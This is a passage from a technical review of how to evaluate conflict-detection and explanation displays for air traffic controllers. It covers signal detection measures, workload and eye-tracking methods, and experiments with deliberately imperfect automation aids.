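Text can give reasons that are hard to draw, for example that turning aircraft A adds less distance than turning aircraft B. It can also be very short. Controllers interviewed by Fennedy and colleagues suggested a "Why?" button that brings up a brief message or highlights the relevant traffic, and one thought keywords would be enough, without perfect English.

Whether the stated reason is faithful depends on how the software works. Nunes and colleagues planned text explaining, for example, that one solution takes an aircraft less far from its route than another. If the software was trained with a penalty for longer routes, distance does affect its choice. But one of their networks learned only to reproduce the headings that controllers had chosen. If that network proposed the shorter route, the explanation would still describe the two routes correctly, but the network would have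 proposed it because controllers had turned aircraft that way in similar situations. A controller can check the distances on the radar screen but has no way to find out why the network proposed that route.

### Feature attribution for learned models

Feature attribution ranks a model's inputs by how strongly each one affects the output. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, applied it to an agent trained by trial and reward to steer one aircraft around a circular no-fly zone, in an area 40 miles square. The agent receives six numbers, which are the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance from the target and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. A neural network estimates the total future reward, Q, for turning 5 degrees left, flying straight on or turning 5 degrees right, and the trained agent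 takes the action with the highest estimate. The explanation is a gradient:

saliency = ∂Q_max / ∂s

Here s is the set of six inputs and Q_max is the highest of the three estimates. The gradient measures how fast Q_max changes when each input changes slightly, and a bar chart shows the relative sizes. Near the zone, the bars for the zone's coordinates were the longest, and later the bar for the distance to the target was. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as the agent's priorities shifting from safety to reaching its goal.

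The bars are faithful in the narrow sense that they come from the network itself, but a long bar for the zone's centre is poor evidence that the agent was keeping track of the zone. In this set-up, the zone is always in the middle of the area. The network was never trained with the zone anywhere else, so it could have learned to avoid the zone from the aircraft's own coordinates.

The gradient also explains the value of the best action, but a controller would want to know why the agent chose that action. If moving the aircraft a mile raised all three estimates by 10, the bar would be long but the choice would stay the same. The reason for going left instead of straight on depends on the difference between two estimates, which this chart doesn't show. The task had no second aircraft and no controller took part, so the work demonstrates a method but provides little evidence about conflicts.

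Even a faithful ranking may be of little use to a controller. Fennedy and colleagues report that the ARTIMATION project, which also produced the heatmap, tried three attribution methods (SHAP, LIME and DALEX) on predictions of take-off delay. The charts used red bars for factors that lengthened the delay and green bars for factors that shortened it. Controllers preferred DALEX but criticised all three because the charts did not show why the chosen factors mattered operationally.

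Researchers can check an attribution by changing the input it names and running the software again. In the earlier climbing example, A and B lose separation if B climbs at 1,000 feet a minute and stay separated at 750. If a detection aid warns about the pair and its display gives the rate of climb as the deciding factor, rerunning the aid with 750 feet a minute should remove the warning. If the warning stays, the explanation is wrong about the software, even if it sounds sensible. A team can run this check on every scenario before the first participant arrives. Without the check, a poor result could mean either that explanations don't help or that these ones were false.

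### When controllers want an explanation

In *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, Zou and Borst (2026) asked 12 licensed controllers and 12 drone experts what they would want to see while supervising software that routes drones near Rotterdam The Hague Airport. The questionnaire listed 20 items. Some were operational, such as the proposed route and the predicted minimum separation, and some were constraints, such as wind and battery range. Others, which Zou and Borst call engineering transparency, concerned the algorithm's inner workings, including an animation of its search.

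Participants rated how useful each item would be in a simple case with one drone, a case in which the software failed to find a route, and a complex case with several drones. They rated the items first from written descriptions and then from drawings, which covered only the simple and complex cases.

Controllers and drone experts both rated operational information well above engineering information. The effect sizes were about 0.9, on a scale where 0.5 counts as large, even though both averages included the items on constraints. Going by the written descriptions, controllers valued the software's inner workings more when it failed than when traffic was complex. But the reported tests don't establish a difference between the failure and the simple case for controllers, and for drone experts they found no difference between any of the conditions. More than a quarter of the controllers would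 never display the inner workings.

Some opinions on probability count against uncertainty displays. Drone experts tended to like seeing the predicted probability of a loss of separation, but one controller objected that "ATC does not control considering probability", and another would increase the separation whatever the number. Controllers put more weight on traffic information, namely where separation would be lost and how close the aircraft would come. The opinions were about still pictures of an imagined drone system that had already found the conflict and was proposing a new route, so they are only indirect evidence about what controllers need from a detection aid.

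Interviews by Fennedy and colleagues, again about resolution advice, suggest that controllers may not look at an explanation when researchers most hope they will. Five of the eight controllers said they wouldn't need an explanation if they doubted the advice because the system was new to them, and one of them said that distrust would make any explanation suspect. Only half wanted an explanation when they disagreed with the advice. An experiment that puts the explanation behind a button should therefore record who presses it and when, so that researchers can tell whether an explanation failed to help or was never opened.

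## Measuring detection, efficiency and workload

A display can lead participants to report more conflicts either by helping them tell conflicts from safe pairs of aircraft or by making them more willing to answer "conflict" whatever they see. Counting only the conflicts they find doesn't distinguish these effects, so researchers also have to count the safe pairs that participants wrongly report as conflicts.

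### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

When a participant judges one pair of aircraft at a time, each answer has one of four outcomes. "Conflict" is a hit if the pair is in conflict and a false alarm if it is safe. "No conflict" is a miss if the pair is in conflict and a correct rejection if it is safe. The hit rate is the share of conflicts that the participant reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe pairs they report as conflicts.

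Signal detection theory, which engineers first used to rate radio receivers, assumes that every pair gives the participant some impression of danger. Conflicts give stronger impressions on average, but the impressions vary and the two groups overlap. The participant answers "conflict" when the impression is stronger than some threshold, the criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas for sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c):

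d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50 per cent, 0.84 for 80 per cent and 1.28 for 90 per cent, and −0.84 for 20 per cent and −1.28 for 10 per cent. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the average impressions from a conflict and from a safe pair. A participant with a d′ of 0 can't tell conflicts from safe pairs. A participant with a criterion of 0 favours neither answer, and one with a negative criterion is more inclined to say "conflict".

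Suppose a plain display and an explanation display give these results:

| Display | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 10% | 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 | +0.22 |
| Explanation | 90% | 20% | 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 | −0.22 |

Participants found more conflicts with the explanation only because they answered "conflict" more readily. They were no better at telling conflicts from safe pairs, and asking them to report anything suspicious might have had the same effect with the plain display. If the explanation had raised the hit rate to 90 per cent and left the false-alarm rate at 10 per cent, d′ would have risen to 2.56.

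A lower criterion may still be worthwhile, because missing a conflict is far more serious than making a needless check. But among 1,000 pairs with 10 conflicts, as in the earlier example of an accurate aid, participants would find 8 conflicts and raise 99 false alarms with the plain display, and find 9 and raise 198 with the explanation. Their share of correct answers would fall from 90 to 80 per cent. If half the pairs were conflicts, it would be 85 per cent with either display. Percentage correct is therefore a poor way to compare displays, because it depends on how common conflicts are and counts misses and false alarms equally.

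The formula for d′ assumes that impressions from conflicts and from safe pairs both follow bell curves of the same width. If they don't, d′ changes whenever the criterion does. Suppose the average impressions are 2 units apart, with a standard deviation of 1 for safe pairs and 1.5 for conflicts. A participant who sets her criterion halfway between the averages gets a d′ of 1.67. If she lowers it to the average for safe pairs, d′ drops to 1.33, though her impressions of the traffic haven't changed. Researchers can't detect this from yes-or-no answers alone, but they can check the assumption by asking for ratings, for example from "certainly safe" to "certainly a conflict", and calculating a hit rate and a false-alarm rate at each step of the scale.

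In a small experiment, a participant can also find every conflict. Finding all 10 gives a hit rate of 100 per cent, for which z is infinite. Stanislaw and Todorov describe one remedy, which is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of conflicts, and to do the same for false alarms and safe pairs. The hit rate becomes 10.5/11, which gives a z of 1.69, while a participant who finds 100 conflicts out of 100 gets 2.58. The corrected score depends partly on the number of trials, so each display needs to be tested with the same number.

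In a full sector, researchers also have to decide what counts as a safe pair. Suppose there are 22 aircraft with one conflict among their 231 pairs, and a participant wrongly reports two safe pairs as conflicts. Counting all 230 safe pairs gives a false-alarm rate of 0.9 per cent. If only 20 of them were close enough in altitude and direction to need checking, the rate is 10 per cent. With a hit rate of 80 per cent, d′ is 3.2 on the first count and 2.1 on the second. Either count works for comparing two displays on the same traffic, but d′ values from studies that counted differently are not comparable.

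Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, object to classing every pair of aircraft as either a conflict or safe. A controller may want to act urgently on two aircraft 8 miles apart when many are climbing and descending, but not be troubled by two in level cruise that pass at 6 miles. Their method gives each pair a degree of conflict between 0 and 1. If the pair with a 58 per cent risk from the earlier example counts as 0.58 of a conflict, the answer "conflict" scores 0.58 of a hit and 0.42 of a false alarm. This suits pairs near the limit, but researchers have to choose the rule that turns distances into degrees, and the scores depend on that rule.

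The choice of measure can change which effects are statistically significant. *Comparing three methods of measuring human judgment performance* (2002) reports this for an experiment on predicting air traffic conflicts from noisy sensor data, analysed with standard signal detection, fuzzy signal detection and a third method. A team that picks its measure after seeing the data could probably find one that favours its display.

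### Response time and time left

Response time runs from a defined starting point, such as the moment both aircraft are on the screen, to the participant's report. Time left runs from the report to the predicted loss of separation. On identical traffic, the two measures give the same information, because a participant who reports ten seconds sooner has ten seconds more left. They differ when the starting point moves relative to the predicted loss of separation. If one detection aid warns six minutes before the loss and another warns four minutes before, participants may respond equally fast to both but have two more minutes to act with the first.

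Participants can usually trade speed for accuracy. A possible conflict that is hard to judge eight minutes ahead is easier to judge four minutes later, so participants who wait will make fewer mistakes but have less time to resolve the conflict. An explanation takes time to read and may also encourage people to wait. If it raises d′ and slows responses, researchers can't tell from d′ alone whether the explanation or the extra time helped. One way to find out is to have participants answer at the same set moment with and without the explanation.

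In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor on target while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would pass within 3 miles. Twelve pilots had an alert that missed conflicts as often as it gave false alarms, and twelve others had one that gave four false alarms for every miss. The pilots whose alert gave more false alarms responded about a second later in some conditions, but their average d′ was 3.38, against 1.89 in the other group. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that conflicts became easier to recognise because the delay gave them more time to develop. They concede that much of the gain remains unexplained, and a second seems too little to account for it.

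Missed conflicts have no response time, so averaging only the detected ones can make a better display look worse. Suppose a sector contains six easy conflicts and four hard ones. With the plain display, a participant finds the easy ones after 30 seconds each and misses the hard ones, so her average is 30 seconds. With the explanation, she finds the easy ones just as fast and the hard ones after 90 seconds each. Her average rises to 54 seconds because she detected four more conflicts.

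Researchers can include misses in the average detection time by assigning each one the whole time available. If that was four minutes, the plain display's average becomes 114 seconds and the explanation display's stays at 54. Plotting the share of conflicts still undetected at each moment is more informative, and it includes the misses without inventing a time for them. Researchers can also report the share of conflicts detected with at least, say, two minutes left. That figure is easy to explain to a controller, but it ignores how long before or after that limit each report came.

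When participants can give instructions, the time of the first instruction is not a safe measure of when they detected the conflict. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2008), in *The Complexity of Signal Detection*, describe how controllers sometimes act before any alert, and sometimes see an alert but wait until they know more. A late instruction may therefore follow an early detection. A controller may also remove a conflict by accident, by climbing an aircraft for some other reason, and that conflict is neither a hit nor a miss.

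### Efficiency

Efficiency measures describe the resources used to deal with a conflict. They apply mainly to tests of resolution advice, but a detection aid can affect them too, because an earlier warning allows a smaller manoeuvre.

- **Time from detection to resolution.** This runs from the moment the participant or the software identifies the conflict to the instruction that removes it.
- **Number of instructions.** Each one takes radio time and needs a correct reply from the pilot. Fewer isn't always better, since a single change of altitude may leave an aircraft at a level where it burns more fuel, while two small turns might have cost it almost nothing.
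- **Added flight distance.** In the worked example, A can pass behind B by turning right 5 degrees or in front by turning left 17. If A turns back by the same amount halfway along a 100-mile leg, the right turn adds 0.4 miles and the left turn 4.6, which is about 35 seconds of flying.
- **Traffic handled.** This is the number of aircraft that pass through the sector in a given time. In a scripted simulation the researchers have fixed that number, so it can't show a benefit unless participants are free to refuse or delay aircraft, or the traffic grows until they can't cope.

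These measures are harder to interpret when the system also recommends solutions. The genetic algorithm that Cartocci and colleagues used already scores its solutions on route length and number of turns, so a participant who accepts every proposal will do well on both measures, even without seeing an explanation or looking at the traffic. Better efficiency scores in such a test are therefore stronger evidence about the optimiser and how often participants accepted its advice than about the display.

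### NASA's comparison of detecting and resolving

A controller who searches the traffic for conflicts already knows something about each one when she finds it, while one who relies on warnings may know nothing about a conflict until the warning appears. In May 2015, NASA's Ames Research Center tested whether this makes a difference. Eight retired en-route controllers, with an average of nearly 25 years' experience, each worked a simulated high-altitude sector alone. Traffic peaked at either 18 aircraft, as on a present-day shift, or 22. Four more retired controllers ran the neighbouring airspace, and 12 pseudo-pilots flew the aircraft. Each participant completed 20 runs over three days, some lasting 20 minutes and others 60.

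In one condition, participants had to find each conflict, mark it with a keyboard entry and resolve it. In the other, they only resolved conflicts. To keep them from searching, the simulator hid all traffic until the software detected a conflict, then showed the whole sector with the two aircraft highlighted. It hid the traffic again once no conflict remained. Neither condition included an explanation.

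Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, measured the time from detection of a conflict to the instruction that resolved it. Participants who only resolved conflicts gave that instruction within 30 seconds in 49 per cent of cases, compared with 59 per cent for those who also detected them. The gap was widest in heavy traffic, at 51 against 64 per cent. It also appeared when both aircraft would be level at the loss of separation (52 against 61 per cent) and when at least one would be climbing or descending (36 against 43 per cent), though there were far fewer conflicts of the second kind. Mercer and colleagues concluded that taking part in detection helps controllers resolve conflicts faster.

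A second analysis, *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, weakened that conclusion. Mercer, Gabets and colleagues looked only at the 60-minute runs and found that 51 per cent of resolutions came within 30 seconds when participants only resolved conflicts, and 53 per cent when they also had to detect them.

| 60-minute runs | Resolve only, 18 aircraft | Detect and resolve, 18 aircraft | Resolve only, 22 aircraft | Detect and resolve, 22 aircraft |
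|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved within 30 s | 52% | 51% | 49% | 59% |
| Average time to resolution | 46.8 s | 69.9 s | 43.1 s | 66.4 s |
| Workload rating (1 to 6) | 1.69 | 2.48 | 2.11 | 3.12 |
| Correct answers about the traffic | 74.5% | 77.8% | 70.3% | 74.3% |
| Time to a correct answer | 6.9 s | 6.2 s | 7.3 s | 5.9 s |

In heavy traffic, participants who both detected and resolved conflicts gave more of their instructions within 30 seconds than those who only resolved them, but took longer on average. This could happen if some of their other resolutions came very late. Over both traffic levels, participants averaged 45 seconds when they only resolved conflicts and 68 seconds when they also detected them. With eight participants, the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.088), although the paper's discussion treats it as significant.

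The response times are also hard to compare because timing started at different events. When participants only resolved conflicts, it started when the software found the conflict. When they also had to detect conflicts, it started when they marked the conflict with a keyboard entry, so a controller who forgot the entry until just before speaking to the pilot would get a response time close to zero. A conflict that a participant never marked has no starting time. In the resolving-only condition, participants who had been looking at a blank screen sometimes had to separate overlapping labels before they could read anything.

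Resolution time, even when measured perfectly, excludes the time spent searching for the conflict. Suppose the software finds a conflict six minutes before the loss of separation and the controller resolves it in 50 seconds, leaving more than five minutes. Another controller spots the same conflict four minutes ahead and resolves it in 20 seconds. Her resolution time is shorter, but she has only 3 minutes 40 seconds left. In NASA's data, participants who only resolved conflicts gave very few instructions with less than 200 seconds remaining, while those who also detected them gave many. Screen recordings showed that some of the late instructions were deliberate, because the controller was fitting the turn into a larger plan.

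The blank screen makes the experiment a poor guide to ordinary detection aids, which leave the traffic visible. Mercer and colleagues did not intend the blank screen for real operations, and they left out tools that would help a controller understand a new conflict quickly. An explanation display is such a tool, and NASA's result suggests looking for its benefit in the seconds after a warning. However, the second analysis makes it less clear that there is a delay for the display to remove.

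### Workload and situation awareness

The simplest way to measure workload is to ask participants to rate it. In the NASA runs, a keypad prompted them to do so every three minutes on a scale from 1 to 6. Other studies use a questionnaire after each run, which avoids interrupting participants but relies on their memory, so they may overlook two frantic minutes in an otherwise calm half-hour. People also use the scale differently, and one controller may give a 3 where another would give a 5, so it is safer to compare each person's ratings across displays than to compare groups.

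Low workload isn't necessarily good. Workload ratings fell when NASA's participants only had to resolve conflicts, but for part of that time they had nothing to look at. A controller who has stopped searching because the aid seems reliable would also report low workload.

Performance on a second task can show effort that is not visible in main-task performance. When Wickens and Colcombe made the tracking cursor less stable in their first experiment, tracking error nearly doubled and pilots responded to conflicts more slowly. Their sensitivity (d′) did not change significantly, so d′ alone would not have shown that the harder tracking task had any effect.

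NASA measured situation awareness with the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which controllers answer questions about the traffic while the simulation continues. After each workload rating, a window opened with a yes-or-no question that the team had prepared with three other retired controllers. Researchers score the accuracy of the answers and the time taken to give correct ones. The idea is that a controller who understands the traffic either knows the answer or knows where to look for it. A common alternative is to freeze the simulation and blank the screen before asking questions, which tests memory.

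Accuracy did not differ significantly between NASA's two conditions, but participants who only resolved conflicts took about a second longer to answer correctly, 7.1 seconds against 6.1. Mercer and colleagues doubt that such a small difference matters. If participants guessed when they didn't know, 75 per cent correct on yes-or-no questions means they knew only half the answers. Because the traffic was hidden between conflicts, a question could also appear when there was nothing on the screen to consult, in which case it tested memory rather than whether participants knew where to look.

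Questions like these disturb the task they measure. A 60-minute run with one question every three minutes contains about 20, and at six or seven seconds each they take more than two minutes, in addition to the time spent on workload ratings. Some of that time may fall just when a conflict is becoming visible. A question about whether two particular aircraft will pass safely also prompts the participant to compare them. Mercer and colleagues describe the interruption as minimal, but they report no runs without questions for comparison. A team could leave the questions out of half the runs to see whether detection changes, and could avoid asking about pairs that are about to come into conflict.

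### Eye tracking and brain activity

Eye tracking records where participants look, for how long and in what order, without asking them questions. It can help show whether a participant who missed a conflict misjudged the pair of aircraft or never compared them. It also shows whether participants looked at the explanation before deciding.

An eye tracker may not be precise enough to distinguish a look at an aircraft from a look at its neighbour's label on a crowded radar screen. An error of one degree, seen from 60 centimetres away, is about a centimetre on the screen, or 2 miles if the screen is 50 centimetres wide and shows 100 miles of airspace. Looks at an explanation are easier to track when it has its own panel than when it is drawn over the traffic. A long look is also ambiguous, because people look for a long time at things they find useful and at things they can't understand. Pupils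 widen with mental effort, but they also respond to light, so a bright display and a dark one will give different readings even when the effort is the same.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Cartocci and colleagues used a headset with five electrodes over the front of the head and three towards the back, over the parietal region. Their workload index rests on two rhythms. Theta activity at the front tends to grow as a task becomes more demanding, while alpha activity over the parietal region tends to shrink:

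workload index = frontal theta power / parietal alpha power

Power here is the strength of the signal within a frequency band. If theta rises by 10 per cent and alpha falls by 10 per cent, the index rises by 22 per cent.

The bands differ from person to person, so participants first sat with their eyes closed for a minute, when alpha is strongest, and the researchers found the frequency at which it peaked. The alpha band covers frequencies within 2 hertz (cycles per second) of that peak, and the theta band covers the 4 hertz below the alpha band. For someone with a peak at 10 hertz, alpha is 8 to 12 hertz and theta is 4 to 8. Software then corrected for blinks, cut the recording into one-second pieces and marked as faulty any piece where the signal went beyond ±80 microvolts.

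The index's main advantage over ratings is that it tracks effort from second to second and doesn't depend on what people are willing to admit. But it can't distinguish effort spent understanding the explanation from effort spent on the traffic, and a low value could come from a clear display or from a participant who has stopped paying attention. Parietal alpha also responds to visual input, so two displays with different amounts of drawing on the screen could give different values even if the judgement were equally hard. Speaking adds noise from the face and jaw muscles, which is a problem because controllers work largely by radio.

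## Testing displays when the automation is wrong

If a detection aid is always right, participants can get a perfect score without looking at the traffic, by reporting only the pairs it flags. Suppose a test contains 40 pairs of aircraft and the aid judges them all correctly. A participant who checks each judgment against the radar picture and one who accepts them all without checking both score 40. If the aid is wrong about four pairs, the participant who accepts everything scores 36, while one who checks and catches three of the four errors scores 39.

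If the aid is never wrong, participants also lose points whenever they override it. Any display that makes them readier to accept the aid's output will therefore raise their scores, even if the explanations are nonsense. Calibrated trust and blind trust lead to different answers only when the aid is wrong, so researchers have to deliberately include some errors in the test.

### Planting the errors

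The easiest way to plant an error is to reverse the aid's answer for a few aircraft pairs. That works for a plain warning but not for an explanation display, because nothing in the software caused the reversed answer. Researchers would have to invent an explanation, and the test result would depend on how convincing they made it.

It is better to give the aid a wrong input and let it compute both the answer and the explanation. In the earlier climbing example, the aid raises a false alarm if B climbs at a safe 750 feet a minute but the aid's input is 1,000. If the two figures are swapped, it misses a conflict. A display that shows the assumed rate of climb gives participants a fair chance of catching the false alarm, because the altitude on B's radar label rises more slowly than the displayed rate.

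Explanation displays usually appear only with a warning, so when the aid misses a conflict, the participant has no explanation to read. The display can help directly only if it also covers aircraft pairs that the aid judged safe, for instance with their predicted miss distances. It can still do harm, because good explanations of correct warnings may convince participants that they no longer need to search for conflicts themselves. A test whose only planted errors are false alarms would not reveal this harm.

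In a NASA talk, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) argued that people cope worst with automation's first failure because they don't expect it. In one experiment he described, participants practised moving a simulated robotic arm for several hours with perfect automation, then completed six more trials without an error. On the seventh, the automation had the wrong coordinates and steered the arm towards a table. Participants with a full autopilot had done best until then but did worst on this trial. Those who steered by a guidance line on the screen did little worse than under manual control, although the line was also wrong.

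Each participant encounters the aid's first error only once, so the results are coarse. Suppose 9 of 12 participants catch that error with an explanation and 5 of 12 catch it without one. If the explanation made no difference, a gap at least that wide would occur about one time in five. Later errors provide more data, but by then participants know that the aid can fail and will probably check it more often. Researchers should therefore report results for the first error separately.

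Instructions can also change the result. If researchers say nothing about errors, some participants will assume that the aid is perfect and others that the experiment contains a trick. If researchers say the aid is right 85 per cent of the time, everyone starts with a good idea of its overall reliability, and the display can only help them judge individual cases. That is reasonable to test, as long as the researchers don't credit the display with participants' overall calibration. If they say only that the aid sometimes makes mistakes, the display can also help participants learn how reliable it is overall. Participants with different displays need the same instructions.

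### How often the aid should be wrong

Researchers at the FAA looked for the reliability below which an aid does more harm than good. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, combined 34 comparisons from 12 studies of people working with and without an imperfect aid. They measured each benefit in standard deviations of performance (d) and fitted a line:

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

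The line crosses zero at a reliability of 65 per cent, so an aid that is right more often than that should help. However, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the crossing point runs from 39 to 72 per cent. All the harmful effects came from two studies by one research group, and without them there would be no crossing point to estimate.

The 65 per cent figure is a poor guide for controllers. Rein and colleagues report that only one of the 12 studies concerned air traffic control and that most participants were not experts at their task. Novices have more to gain from a mediocre aid because they start from a low level. The analysis also covered only studies in which participants had encountered errors in training or knew that the aid was imperfect, so it provides little evidence about a first failure that nobody expects.

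Reliability also depends on which safe pairs of aircraft the researchers count. Rein and colleagues calculated it for the FAA's conflict probe, a medium-term detection aid, using recorded Washington traffic in which engineers had shifted flights in time to create conflicts. The test included every pair that came within 25 miles and 4,000 feet. The best version of the probe classified 96 per cent of these pairs correctly. But controllers would easily dismiss many of the safe pairs, and when Rein and colleagues gave the probe no credit for safe pairs it didn't flag, the best score fell to 19 per cent.

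The share of warnings that are correct avoids this problem, but it changes with how common conflicts are. If h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of pairs that are in conflict, then

share of warnings that are correct = hp / [hp + f(1 − p)]

The formula gives the following results for the accurate aid in the earlier example, which flags 95 per cent of conflicts and 5 per cent of safe pairs.

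| Share of pairs in conflict | Warnings that are correct | Unflagged pairs that are safe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 16% | 99.95% |

The aid is the same in every row, but how a participant should treat its warnings depends on how common conflicts are. Accepting every warning is sensible when half the pairs are conflicts, but each warning needs checking when only one pair in 100 is. At that lower rate, the aid would have to flag fewer than 1 per cent of safe pairs for even half its warnings to be correct.

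The FAA's probe comes close to the bottom row. In traffic from Washington and Chicago, it detected between 91 and 99 per cent of conflicts and flagged roughly 4 to 13 per cent of safe pairs, depending on the software version. Only 10 to 25 per cent of its alerts were correct. Together, these rates imply that one or two pairs in 100 were conflicts. The best new settings for Washington cut false alarms per correct alert from about nine to four.

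In laboratory tasks where half the pairs are conflicts, participants therefore learn that warnings are nearly always right. Copying the real proportion would take far too long, since a participant would have to judge 2,000 pairs to see 20 conflicts. Researchers can instead set the proportion of warnings that are correct. If one warning in five is to be correct, a session with 20 warnings needs only 4 conflicts and 16 false alarms. Misses are harder to include, because an aid with a 95 per cent hit rate misses one conflict for every 19 it catches. A team that wants several misses per person has to make the aid miss more often than it would in service, and has to report that it did so.

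### Experiments with imperfect aids

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested a conflict detection aid with experienced controllers. They simulated a future in which pilots choose their own routes and keep themselves separated, while controllers watch and step in only if that fails. In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and it improved the controllers' performance and lowered their workload. In the second, it was inaccurate, and controllers detected a particular conflict better without it, a problem that the first experiment alone would have missed.

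In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) compared the effects of an aid's misses and false alarms on 12 controllers handling a mixture of ordinary traffic and aircraft that manoeuvred freely. Controllers found conflicts sooner and more accurately with a reliable aid than with none. Their performance fell significantly when the aid was imperfect. It fell slightly further when the aid was prone to misses than when it was prone to false alarms, though the difference was marginal. After using an imperfect aid, controllers felt more confident about working without one.

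Controllers can do worse with an unreliable aid than with a reliable one and still do no worse than with no aid. For the 2010 journal version of the experiment, Rein and colleagues list one aid that caught two conflicts in three and gave no false alarms, and another that caught every conflict, though a quarter of its alerts were false. Controllers did about as well with the aid that missed conflicts as they did manually (d = 0.07), and significantly better with the one that gave false alarms (d = 0.49). These averages include the cases in which the aid was right, so they could hide harm on the conflicts it missed. The aids also differed in how often they were wrong, so this is an uneven comparison of the two kinds of error.

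Software that correctly detects a conflict may still give bad resolution advice, such as a manoeuvre that creates a secondary conflict with a third aircraft. In *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, Trapsilawati and colleagues tested 24 participants, half in medium traffic and half in heavy traffic, under four conditions: no advice, reliable advice, unreliable advice with a short time before the secondary conflict, and unreliable advice with a long time before it. Advice improved performance and reduced workload even when it was unreliable. Participants trusted unreliable advice less than reliable advice but depended on it just as much.

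It is hard to tell whether that result is good or bad. Continuing to use the advice is sensible if most of it is sound, but the overall rate of use doesn't show whether participants rejected the bad proposals. Measuring the use of good and bad advice separately, as reliance ratios do, would show this.

Wickens's analysis is less reassuring, because it found that participants' success in preventing losses of separation dropped sharply when the software made its first mistake. He combined two of Trapsilawati's experiments, with 48 participants who all had some experience of air traffic control. They worked through several blocks with perfect advice before that mistake, and in the unreliable blocks one proposal in six was wrong. Averaging results over a whole block of trials can hide the drop.

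Half of the 48 participants also had a vertical display, which showed the aircraft and the proposed manoeuvre in profile. It helped slightly when the advice was right and much more at the first failure. Wickens calls this transparency, but the display showed traffic information and did not explain how the software chose its advice. It probably helped because a normal radar screen shows altitude only as numbers, while the profile let participants see where a proposed climb would lead. Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) report that both novices and professionals benefited from the advice and the vertical display.

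An FAA simulation with eight controllers was meant to show how reliability affects the use of a conflict probe. Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016), in *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, planned to test five levels of reliability from 59.9 to 85.7 per cent, mainly by varying the number of false alarms. The researchers selected the right settings before each run, but one program failed to pass them to another, and every run used the defaults. They discovered this only during the analysis, when the results didn't follow the expected pattern. Only 6 of the 12 conditions had run roughly as designed. Any team that plants errors should record what the aid actually displayed and check the record after the first session.

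The same simulation also produced unplanned false alarms. Another wrong setting made some alerts appear in the ordinary red instead of a muted colour. Controllers often noticed early that these alerts concerned aircraft at different altitudes, and Willems and colleagues saw almost no sign that anyone acted on clearly false ones. A false alarm that controllers can recognise from the radar label is a nuisance, but it is a weak test of overtrust.

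Adding the probe to the main radar display, instead of showing it only on the neighbouring planning screen, more than halved the time controllers took to correct a poor altitude instruction. But observers rated the controllers' situation awareness lower, because the controllers were reacting to alerts and searching less for themselves. The observers sat beside the controllers and occasionally helped them, so their ratings were not fully independent. In one run, a controller turned an aircraft away from restricted airspace and into the path of another. The probe gave no alert, and after the short-term alert went off the controller said, "I completely forgot about it." One remark can't prove that the missing alert caused the lapse, but a test with planted misses should look for cases like this.

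### False alarms in working control rooms

In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined recordings of 495 real short-term alerts for a "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms make controllers respond slowly to true alerts or ignore them. Overall, 45 per cent of the alerts were false, with the share ranging from 28 to 58 per cent. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but the study found no evidence that the ignored alerts were true or that responses took longer there. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), gives slightly different totals (497 alerts, 47 per cent false). It adds that the data came from five facilities and that more false alerts were not associated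 with more losses of separation.

This is good evidence against a strong cry-wolf effect in those five facilities, because it comes from controllers doing their ordinary work. It doesn't show that false alarms are harmless for every kind of aid. Controllers who act before a short-term alert have found the conflict by other means, so they hardly need the alert. A medium-term aid warns earlier, when the controller may not yet have noticed the pair, so ignoring a correct warning could waste several minutes. Five facilities may also be too few to reveal a small effect. Worryingly, when a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers depended more on the system to alert them but were less inclined to act on its alerts.

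Estimates of how many alerts are useless depend on how "useless" is defined. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, used the duration of alerts and whether and when controllers responded to estimate that 62 per cent of en-route conflict alerts were unnecessary. An alert can be geometrically correct but still unnecessary if the controller has already dealt with the pair of aircraft.

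A much more extreme case comes from West Africa. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, a 2024 Cranfield University study by Diack, Blundell and Li, examined all 315 short-term alerts that one upper-airspace system produced in 11 months. Three experienced controllers checked the alerts and found that two were valid, so 99.4 per cent were false. In 229 cases the system had treated one aircraft as two because its radar position did not match the satellite navigation position it broadcast. Another 29 alerts involved no real aircraft. Some of the rest arose because controllers closed an aircraft's flight record shortly before it left their airspace.

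Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 73 per cent said the false alerts increased their workload and 38 per cent said they reduced their situation awareness. About a quarter suppressed the alerts, while the others looked at each one before acknowledging it. Diack and colleagues recorded no incident involving a false or missed alert. But there were only two valid alerts in 11 months, far too few to show whether controllers would respond properly to one.

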